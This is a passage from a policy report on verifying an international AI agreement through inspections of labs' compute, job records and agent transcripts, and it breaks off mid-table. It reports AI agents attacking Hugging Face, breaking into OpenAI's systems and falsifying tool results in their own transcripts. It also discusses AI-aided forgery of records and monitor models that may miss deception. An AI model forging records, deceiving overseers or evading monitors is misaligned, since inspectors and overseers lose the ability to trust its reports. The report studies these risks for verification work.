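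Computing power resembles growth medium in that a lab can use it for permitted or forbidden work, and inspectors can compare the amount with the lab's stated needs. However, Iraq had imported about 195 times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year, whereas inspectors at an AI lab would probably be looking for a discrepancy of a few percent.

### False results at a drug maker

Inspectors can also detect fabrication by comparing a company's own records, if the people who falsified one record did not alter another. In 2005, US Food and Drug Administration inspectors compared the test results reported by Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, with the data on its laboratory computers. The data included audit trails, which log changes to each analysis. The inspectors found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. The company recalled all its products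 that May and filed for bankruptcy in July. Four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007.

The company owned both sets of records, so they were not strictly independent. But the computers had recorded the changes automatically, and the staff had not removed the evidence. An AI lab's engineers would probably understand their logging systems better than most chemists understand theirs, so inspectors should not expect the engineers to overlook such evidence.

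### A month of computing time

Inspectors can check a whole cluster by comparing the computing time available with the time that the records explain. Take an invented cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. One chip working for one hour is a GPU-hour, so in 30 days the cluster offers

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours.

The lab's records might explain 6.9 million of them:

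| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs that finished | 5,900,000 |
| Jobs that failed or that users cancelled | 400,000 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 250,000 |
| Idle chips | 350,000 |
| **Explained** | **6,900,000** |
| **Unexplained** | **300,000** |

The unexplained part is 4.2% of the total, equivalent to about 417 chips working all month or the whole cluster working for 30 hours.

The amount of AI research that could fit into that gap depends on the speed of the chips. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak and achieves 40% of that in practice, the missing 300,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The draft agreement of November 2025 bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so one month's gap is too small to hide a banned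 run, but three such months would be enough. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the draft starts requiring approval, would take only about 6,900 GPU-hours.

The calculation depends on an accurate chip count. If the lab really had 10,500 chips, the extra 500 would provide 360,000 GPU-hours a month that were missing from the table. UNSCOM (1999) acknowledged that the final figures in its similar accounting for Iraq's weapons started from totals that Iraq had declared and inspectors had not always verified. Inspectors at a lab should therefore count the chips themselves and compare the result with the supplier's delivery records.

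They should also test the entries that explain the time. Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts when working and 0.5 when idle. If the 350,000 GPU-hours recorded as idle were actually spent working, the cluster would have used an extra 280,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 3% of its electricity for the month. A careful engineer might notice that, but a hot week could increase the electricity used for cooling by a similar amount.

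Baker and colleagues propose a more precise version that uses power meters inside the data centre. Inspectors would estimate from the readings how much computing the chips had done and check whether it matched the total for the declared work. This requires predicting accurately how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster, which they list among the unsolved technical problems.

### Why totals miss small experiments

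A project to improve AI may need very little computing time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models and estimated the computation that their developers reported using. Half of the 36 took less than 10<sup>21</sup> operations or a negligible amount. On the assumptions above, 10<sup>21</sup> operations would take one H100

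10<sup>21</sup> / (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 700 hours.

The table converts some of Barnett's figures into time on the invented cluster.

| Innovation | Operations | GPU-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 28 | 0.0004% |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central step in that design | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 430 | 0.006% |
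| An innovation at the 10<sup>21</sup> mark | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 700 | 0.01% |
| Multi-token prediction, the most demanding of the 36 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 267,000 | 3.7% |

The unexplained 300,000 GPU-hours would be enough for more than 400 projects at the 10<sup>21</sup> mark, or for the most demanding project in the catalogue. Even a gap of 4.2% is therefore too large for inspectors to ignore.

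Some innovations need many chips, but only briefly. One method of spreading a training run over a cluster used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s and a negligible number of operations. A ten-minute test on that hardware would take about 80 H100-hours.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, so the projects probably used more compute. If a team made nine failed attempts of the same size for every success, a project estimated at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, which is still only 0.1% of the month's total.

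The computation used to develop new innovations is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that need very little. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost 10% of the hypothetical cluster's monthly computation. Inspectors would easily notice that much missing computing time. But Barnett expects that researchers would run smaller experiments and stop them sooner if computing power were scarce, and a lab hiding its research would have the same incentive.

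Inspectors can therefore use totals to detect a large diversion of computing power, but not a small experiment. To find small experiments, they would have to examine randomly chosen job records in detail or be told about the experiments by staff.

### Innocent discrepancies

Honest labs will have contradictions in their records too, many of them caused by wrong clocks or time zone differences. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai approves an experiment at 18:40, and the scheduler on a cluster in Finland records that it started at 13:05. The job appears to have started before it was approved, but Finland is six hours behind Shanghai in winter, so it started at 19:05 Shanghai time, 25 minutes after the approval. Inspectors can distinguish these errors from falsified approvals by checking other jobs from the same day, because a wrong clock or time zone shifts every record from a machine by the same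 amount, while someone who falsifies approvals usually changes only a few.

Failed jobs are another common cause of mismatches between records. A job that crashes in its first minute may appear in the scheduler but never reach the tracker. Inspectors should expect a matching fault in the machine's own log, and failures spread across many users. They should check some of the failures before accepting a total. UNSCOM found that Iraq had declared 89 missiles destroyed when the real number was 83, to hide that it was making its own missile engines.

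When a lab moves to a new tracker, the software may replace each run's original date with the transfer date. That would affect thousands of runs at once, and an old backup should contain the original dates.

In the invented cluster, the lab might say that 250 broken chips waited 20 days for repair without a ticket, which would account for 120,000 of the missing 300,000 GPU-hours. It might attribute another 150,000 to a migration during which the scheduler recorded nothing for 15 hours. The supplier's replacement orders could confirm the repairs. The migration is more worrying because the chips may have been working during those hours, so inspectors would want the electricity readings and each machine's logs. Even if both explanations are true, 30,000 GPU-hours remain unexplained, enough for more than 40 projects at the 10<sup>21</sup> mark.

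As in staff interviews, inspectors should ask for an explanation before they show the other records. They should then work out what else would be true if the explanation were correct. Iraq's story about the riots implied that hospitals had run out of growth medium, so inspectors could ask whether anyone had sent the hospitals more.

Iraq's later history shows the danger of reading too much into a gap in the records. In February 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that a document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but he warned against concluding that they existed. The speech was published by UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM. In June, after the invasion, he repeated that being unaccounted for does not mean something exists, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).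 The failure to find such weapons after the invasion justified his caution.

In 1991, Iraq destroyed weapons and documents without inspectors present. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that this made a full accounting impossible, and that Iraq's early lies made it almost impossible for the country to convince anyone later. An AI lab that deleted forbidden work before inspectors arrived could end up in the same position, even if it intended to comply from then on. An agreement could reduce that risk by letting labs declare past violations during an opening period and keep the records for inspectors.

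### AI and the cost of forgery

Forging consistent records used to take a lot of skilled work, because someone had to write believable code, messages and results that agreed with each other. AI agents can now write all of these quickly. They could also reduce the number of people who know about the forgery, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

Suppose a forger has an 80% chance of making a false account agree with any one record, and inspectors compare five. If the chances are independent, the account agrees with all five with a probability of

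0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If AI tools raise the chance of successfully forging each record to 99%, the chance of forging all five is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%. Agreement among records that the lab controls would then be almost worthless as evidence. These percentages are invented, but the effect would be similar for any large improvement in forgery.

AI tools do not help a lab change a bill that the Finnish company has already issued, or a hash that the inspectorate already holds. As forgery becomes easier, inspectors should therefore rely more on outside records and on copies made before anyone had a reason to falsify them.

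Inspectors could also check some results by repeating the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning parts of a declared job on a small cluster that both sides have secured. Repeating 1% of the 72-hour test would take about 370 GPU-hours, and an invented result would probably not match the rerun. But inspectors would still need a way to detect code and data designed to pass such a check, which Baker and colleagues consider an open research problem.

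A successful rerun would confirm that the code produces the reported result, but it would not show whether an agent designed the experiment or when a person approved it. To record when approvals happen, the lab could send the inspectorate a hash of each approval as soon as someone signs it. The lab would then have to forge an approval before the job started, when it could just as easily ask a person for a real one.

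## Sealed analysis software and inspector queries

A hash sent to the inspectorate can prove when the lab recorded an approval, but not what the approval covered. To find that out for run 400, inspectors would have to compare the approved settings with the setting the agent changed. They would also learn from those records that the lab was getting better results by sorting its training data by difficulty. The lab fears that inspectors will take such methods home to a rival, while the inspectors fear that the lab will use false or partial records if it makes the comparison itself.

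Sealed analysis software addresses both fears. Both sides agree on a program that runs on the lab's records and gives inspectors only pre-agreed answers. No inspectorate has used one on an AI lab's job records, but outsiders have tried the main parts elsewhere.

### A query from question to answer

Suppose inspectors want to know whether agents at the invented lab started experiments in March without a valid approval. The query would take six steps:

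1. Both sides agree the question and the meaning of each term in it. A program that looked only for an approval number would pass run 400. Inspectors have to trust the lab's description of its records, so the lab gives them mock records with the same fields for testing.
2. Inspectors write the program, both sides read all of it, and each keeps a hash of the final version. Neither has to trust the other, but each has to trust its own reviewers to notice a hidden instruction.
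3. Both sides confirm that the computer is running that version. They have to trust the computer's maker and anyone who could have tampered with it.
4. The lab connects its records. It has to trust that the program cannot copy them elsewhere, while the inspectors have to trust the lab to connect all of them.
5. The program cuts its output to the agreed form, such as a single word, and releases it at a fixed time, because a search that ran longer when it found something would reveal more than the word. The lab relies on this restriction to protect its secrets. The inspectors rely on their earlier review to show that it cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".
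6. Both sides receive the answer at the same moment, with hashes of the program and of the records it read. Whoever hosts the computer can still switch it off, so the agreement should treat an interrupted run as a refusal.

Inspectors also need to keep some information from the lab. If they ask about run 400, the lab learns that someone has told them about it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations are hard to trust when the evaluators lack privacy. The two sides could agree on a general analysis program in advance and let inspectors enter dates and job numbers in encrypted form, so that the lab never sees those details.

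### Confirming which program is running

The third step usually relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the results. Each side requests the signed hashes and compares them with those it expects. The request includes a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old reply.

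A matching hash is useful only if both sides know which source code produced it, so each should be able to compile the published code and get an identical program. The hashes also cover the firmware, the chip's built-in software, so the two sides can reject versions with known security flaws, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes.

The enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. Two companies may accept this assumption, but two rival states probably would not. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese lab would have to trust firms that the US government could pressure. American inspectors would worry that a lab could physically attack a chip kept on its own premises. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides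 have verified, possibly on neutral ground, but the lab would have to send its records there.

The sample rule allows a cheaper solution, because a year of minimum job records fits on a laptop, though transcripts would need a larger machine. The two sides could buy ten identical laptops, each take apart some chosen at random, and run the query on one of the others in a room that both guard. The laptop would have no network connection, and the lab would destroy it afterwards. Both sides would still have to trust that the maker had not altered the whole batch.

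### Three queries for the sample rule

Inspectors could start with a yes-or-no question and ask for more only if the answer justified it. The answers below are invented. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct.

| Query | Answer | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did any agent start a frontier-model experiment in March that no earlier approval covered? | Yes | 1 bit |
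| How many of the 9,400 jobs launched under the standing permission of 12 January needed an approval and had none? | 2,316 | About 13 bits |
| What did the approval for run 400 cover, and what did the run change? | "Approved 18:40: settings A and B. Launched 07:58: setting C changed." | 544 bits, at 8 for each of 68 characters |

The "yes" is enough to establish a violation if the program and records are sound. The count shows whether the lab had one lapse or had stopped asking for approval. The redacted extract lets inspectors check how the program reached its answer. They can see that setting C is missing from the approval, but not that it sorts data by difficulty. The program should choose new letters for each extract, because otherwise inspectors could see how often the lab returned to the same setting.

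### What 200 answers can give away

Two hundred yes-or-no answers can form 2<sup>200</sup> different patterns, so they reveal at most 200 bits. That is 25 bytes, about enough for a four-word sentence and far too little to contain a lab's training code. Answers reveal less when inspectors can predict them. If inspectors are 99% sure each time that the answer will be "no", each answer reveals about 0.08 bits on average, and all 200 reveal about 16 bits.

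The limit holds only if there are just two possible results. If inspectors can also receive an error message, there are three, and the limit rises to

200 × log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 317 bits.

However, some valuable secrets are very short. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one number out of about a million, because each answer halves the range, so two hundred questions could reveal ten of the flagship's training settings with that precision. The lab therefore has to check what each question is about as well as how many there are.

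Counts can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose the software reports that 38 projects used the invented lab's Finnish cluster in March, and that 37 of them used fewer than 500 chips, so one project used 500 or more. Inspectors could then add a start date to the question and learn that this project began on 10 March. They would have found the engineer's larger test of sorting, even though every count covered dozens of projects. A rule against releasing counts below five would not have prevented this.

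One defence is to add a random number to each count. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise to add, so that including or leaving out any one project hardly affects the answer. Its parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, one project can change the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most

e<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.65.

With the usual type of noise, each count would then typically be off by about 2.8, and the difference between two counts by about 4, which is enough to hide a true difference of one.

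Inspectors who asked the same question 100 times could average the noise down to about 0.3. Differential privacy therefore needs a privacy budget. The ε values of all the answers add up, and the software stops answering when they reach an agreed total. A budget of 2 would allow four counts at an ε of 0.5 each. The two sides also have to decide what the noise should hide, because noise that hides one run would not hide a project that made 400 runs in a night.

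Noise that hides one project from a rival also hides one violation from inspectors. A count of 2,316 is just as useful with an error of three, but with the same error, a count of two could mean that the lab never broke the rule. Inspectors need exact answers for rare violations, so a query limit has to protect the lab instead. Both sides would agree on a short list of questions and check them for overlaps beforehand. The software could also refuse to give any count that differed from an earlier one by fewer than, say, ten projects.

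### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Weapons scientists faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but the full reading could reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a sealed system that takes the reading, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the result, typically as a red or green light.

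In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. It measured a plutonium weapon component inside a closed container and showed a light for each of six properties, such as whether the mass of plutonium exceeded a threshold. The visitors got the answers without seeing the readings. But American laboratories had built the equipment, so a real inspector would have needed a way to check that the lights did not turn green regardless of what was in the container.

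Britain and Norway later designed an information barrier together, which let both sides check it for hidden functions. They tried a prototype in a 2009 exercise, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. These trials showed that a sealed device can provide useful information about a secret object. No arms control treaty has relied on one to confirm a warhead, so nobody knows how well it would withstand a state determined to cheat.

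### Remote queries of company data and models

Outsiders have already queried companies' records without seeing them. In a pilot that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. The pilot was a project of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies against extremist content, and used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

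*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers studied Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data for writing their code. The researchers proposed a question and submitted a program, which the company reviewed and allowed to run. They found that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they also learned that the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to queries, but required noise in the answers and set a privacy budget for each query, according to OpenDP, which makes the software that added the noise.

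This pilot is the closest precedent for querying job records, because the researchers got useful results from logs of what a system had done. But both companies took part voluntarily, supplied the data themselves and could refuse any question. Inspectors could not work on those terms. A treaty would have to let companies refuse only questions outside the agreed scope.

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested a secure enclave, which would let each side hide its material from the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were on a call together. At that pace, 200 queries would take more than 93 hours, longer than the 84 hours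 that a challenge inspection may last under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to agree on most of its programs in advance.

The 2024 trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect. In August 2026, Google announced a more demanding test, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first of its kind on a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute put unreleased test questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that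 determine its behaviour), and Google could not see the questions or responses.

*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report written mostly by Google and OpenMined staff, openly describes the pilot's limits. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check its hash, because each build needs Google's private signing keys. Trask and colleagues also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the enclave's report. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. Inspectors who suspected Google of breaking a treaty could not accept it, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave.

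### Separating the answer from the secret

The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks sets a general requirement for such methods, which it calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else inspectors might learn, and the inspected side must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise to ignore other secrets is not enough. The article calls it "conjecture" that monitoring computing power could meet this requirement against a hostile state.

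Job records are easier to filter in some respects. The redacted extract for run 400 shows who approved what and when without revealing the method. The run's purpose is harder to show without revealing the method, because the evidence for it is what the run tested and how the lab used the result, which the lab wants to hide. The lab's purpose labels could be false, so an AI reviewer might have to read the code inside the enclave, and it could make mistakes that inspectors could not see.

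As with the findings of AI code review, a long series of harmless answers can become revealing. War on the Rocks warns that regular summary reports could show the rhythm of a lab's experiments. If the number of agent experiments tripled every spring before a new model came out, a rival could use the next rise to predict a release. The software could report less often and in broad bands, such as "none", "1 to 100" and "more than 100", but inspectors would then take longer to notice a growing problem.

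### Records that nobody connected

Like an AI code reviewer, sealed software can search only what the lab gives it. If the lab never connected its Malaysian cluster, the program could answer "no" for March and be correct about every record it read, and no code review or chip signature would reveal the omission. The program would also fail to detect records that were false from the start, because it would process a forged approval as it would a real one.

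The pilots did not solve this problem. In 2025 Beers and Toner still listed checks for deleted logs and substituted models as possible features of future systems.

The IAEA's early safeguards had a similar gap, which Iraq's secret programme exposed. Better measurements at declared sites would not have been enough to close it. The stronger system that followed made inspections of suspect sites politically easier, and inspectors also use tips from intelligence agencies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system has had no known major failure.

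An AI agreement could narrow the gap by requiring the software to state what each answer covers. At the invented lab, it might report "no unapproved experiments among 214,000 jobs from 44 of 46 known accounts". Inspectors would then know to ask about the other two accounts. The software could also check for missing job numbers and changed hashes, and read the Finnish data centre company's copy of the job records as well as the lab's.

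These checks cover only the systems that inspectors know about. Inspectors would still need outside evidence, such as bills and electricity use, to find others. The agreement should therefore treat a "no" from the software as applying only to the listed records, not as a finding that the lab complied.

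## AI tools for searching lab records

Sealed analysis software works well on job records, which have a field for each fact. Agent transcripts are harder to search this way, because the evidence that an agent went beyond its approval may be two sentences in the middle of a long session. A large lab produces millions of transcripts a week, so inspectors would need AI models to do most of the reading. The best-documented attempt at this took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

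### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access, methods and mistakes in unusual detail.

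OpenAI set most of the terms. It agreed on seven questions with the team, mainly about what the agents did and why, and limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The team could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. It could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the team's investigation had covered a small part of the events, "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express.

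The investigators took no payment. They could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private version. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

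OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days, then invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used | No confident conclusions, because the team did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time to study them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
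| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board, some of which the team already had | The records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

The team discovered the gap in the first set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the last visit, the team drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author.

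The investigators could not examine some records. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it, but they did speak to nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. The team estimated the times from points where a clock reading appeared, such as when an agent ran a command that displayed the date. In a test on actions with known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours off. An error of that size could make a late approval look timely, so inspectors checking the sample rule should take launch times from the job scheduler.

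### The mistakes of GPT-5.6 Sol

The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. They considered it "completely infeasible" to do the same work by hand in the time available.

The investigators searched the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The model read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other agents studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked what they could of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

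The checks found serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten results, but only three to six were real.

For an inspectorate, the most worrying miss was that an early search for deception did not detect falsified records. Some of the agents under investigation had falsified the results of tool calls in their own transcripts. A dedicated search on the last visit found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the set, but missed several cases that the team found by other means. All the falsifications that the team saw were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

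GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," Wijk said in The Indian Express. In an inspection, a tool like this might record an agent's claim that an engineer had approved a run as fact.

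The model was also a suspect, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change with future models.

### From a voluntary investigation to a treaty inspection

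The investigation shows that three people with AI tools can reconstruct a complicated episode from a lab's transcripts in about a week. Before it, one might have doubted that outsiders could understand such records, or that a leading lab would let them read its agents' unedited reasoning.

But OpenAI was cooperating. It had already disclosed the attack, and the investigators were studying its agents' conduct and had no reason to think the company was hiding a violation. They had seven questions, none of them about whether a person had approved an experiment. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no evidence of redaction. A lab that wanted to conceal something could have stopped handing over transcripts after the first 285. The team would still have known from the message board that the set was incomplete, but it could not have demanded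 the rest.

The time the team needed is also discouraging. It learned about the falsified tool results only on its third visit, after four days on site. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is limited to 84 hours, so it would normally have ended by then. A larger team might have been faster, but it would also have had less time to learn the agents' private vocabulary, which Wijk said often confused the analysis.

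The investigators' dependence on the lab's goodwill also affected their writing. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right to return would face less of this pressure.

### A procedure for searching transcripts

Suppose inspectors want to find experiments at the invented lab that agents started without a valid approval. They could search in five steps:

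1. Define the target. Both sides write down what counts as a violation and agree on the answers for some difficult examples, such as run 148, where the agent changed the code only to fix a memory fault. They fix the definition before anyone sees a result.
2. Screen everything. The tool reads every transcript and flags possible violations, with the passage that led to each flag.
3. Read a sample of both groups. Inspectors read some flagged transcripts to see how many are false alarms, and some unflagged ones to look for violations that the tool missed.
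4. Estimate what the tool missed across the whole archive. If the estimate is too high, they change the instructions and screen again.
5. Escalate to people. Inspectors read the full records of the serious cases, compare them with the scheduler and the approval system, and ask the lab to explain. The tool's opinion is not evidence of a violation.

Fixed rules can do some of the screening without an AI model's judgement. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for studying agent transcripts that combines two kinds of scanner. One uses fixed rules to extract recorded facts, such as an agent's settings or its number of tool calls, and the other uses a language model to classify what the agent was doing. For the sample rule, a fixed-rule scanner could compare the launch time with the approval time, and a model could judge whether the approval covered the experiment.

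Inspectors should not rely on keywords to decide what the model reads. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent scored unexpectedly badly. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent had refused to carry out important steps, sometimes without using obvious refusal words. The transcript of run 400 might also lack the word "approval", because the violation is that the agent never asked for it.

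In a long session, an approval and a launch can also be far apart. The engineer signed her approval more than 13 hours before the agent launched run 400, and the launch is in a child agent's transcript. A model that reads transcripts in sections might never receive both events together, so the tool should receive the text of the approval with each section that contains a launch.

OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, reading a million transcripts once would take a little over four hours if they averaged 100,000 tokens each. If they averaged a million tokens, it would take about 42 hours, or half of an 84-hour inspection. Repeated searches like METR's would cost far more than a single reading, about $300 million for a million transcripts at $300 each, so inspectors should save them for transcripts that a cheap first pass has flagged.

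### Accuracy in litigation and in transcript analysis

Lawyers have long used software to search large archives, because each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document. They measure a search by its recall (the share of relevant documents it finds) and its precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant).

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examines a test that Keeling and colleagues conducted for the law firm Redgrave. They compared a generative AI tool with an established process in which human reviewers worked with older machine-learning software. The table's last two columns apply the rates to an invented archive with 1,000 relevant documents.

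| Method | Recall | Precision | Relevant documents found | Documents selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 87.7% | 28.6% | 877 | About 3,070 |
| Human reviewers with older software | 64.4% | 39.2% | 644 | About 1,640 |

The AI tool and the older process were about equally effective when the later study treated them alike, either with or without human review of the selected documents. The AI tool seems much better at finding relevant documents in the original comparison, but there human reviewers could reject the older software's selections, while the AI tool's selections counted without that check.

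This suggests that a human check may discard real violations as well as false alarms. Inspectors should have a second person re-read some of the flags that the first reader rejected. In the study, the reviewers, the person who wrote the AI tool's instructions, and the expert who judged the results had different ideas of what was relevant. A lab and an inspectorate would disagree even more, so anyone who claims that a tool is 90% accurate should say whose judgement it was tested against.

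Agent transcripts are a newer kind of document, and tools for reading them are less consistent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared AI scanners with human graders. The scanners generally agreed with people and were more likely to flag severe problems than mild ones, but their accuracy varied widely with the model and the type of problem. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags for tool failures had almost no relation to the human grades. Inspectors would therefore have to test a tool on the exact violation they are looking for.

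METR searched 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. The search returned ten results, of which three to six were real cases. Nobody read all the transcripts, so nobody knows how many cases the search missed.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an archive contains 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 show a violation. The tool detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts. The flags would be

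100 × 90% = 90 true, and 999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false.

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be a real violation. Checking all 10,089 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, but twenty inspectors who each worked 35 hours during an 84-hour visit would have only 700 hours. Five minutes is also a short time to understand a session that may have lasted all night.

The false-alarm rate affects the workload far more than the detection rate does:

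| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 4,175 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 841 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 89 |

Inspectors short of time might reasonably choose the last tool over the first, even though it misses 30 violations.

Inspectors also may not need to check every flag, because one violation is enough to show that the lab broke the sample rule. If they read the 10,089 flags in random order, they would on average reach the first real violation after about 111, which is roughly nine hours' work for one person. They would need the full 840 hours to count the violations, or to say with any confidence that there were none.

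Widespread violations are easier to find. At the invented lab, agents launched 2,316 jobs without the required approval. If each job appeared in a separate transcript among the million, the same tool would produce about 2,084 true flags and 9,977 false ones, so about one flag in six would be correct.

Violations that the tool missed are much harder to count. In the original example, ten violations remain among 989,911 unflagged transcripts. If inspectors read 1,000 of these at random, which would take 83 hours, they would have about a 1% chance of finding a violation. If they found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts contained violations, which would still allow for almost 3,000. A random sample can reveal common practices that a tool overlooks but cannot rule out rare violations.

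Inspectors could measure the detection rate with less effort by writing perhaps 200 mock transcripts that contain violations and mixing them with the real ones. If the tool flagged 180 of the mock transcripts, its detection rate on cases like these would probably be between 86% and 94%. However, inspectors can include only the kinds of violation they have thought of.

Inspectors can also check the tool against other records, which doesn't depend on their imagination. If, for example, the scheduler and the approval system show 40 jobs that started before anyone approved them, the tool should have flagged the transcripts behind all 40. With METR's 100 messages, the investigators likewise started with one kind of record and looked for its counterpart in another.

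### Who should supply the tool

The choice of tool matters because an AI model could be biased, or someone could have trained it to overlook certain things. Each possible supplier has a different motive:

| Supplier | Advantages | Dangers |
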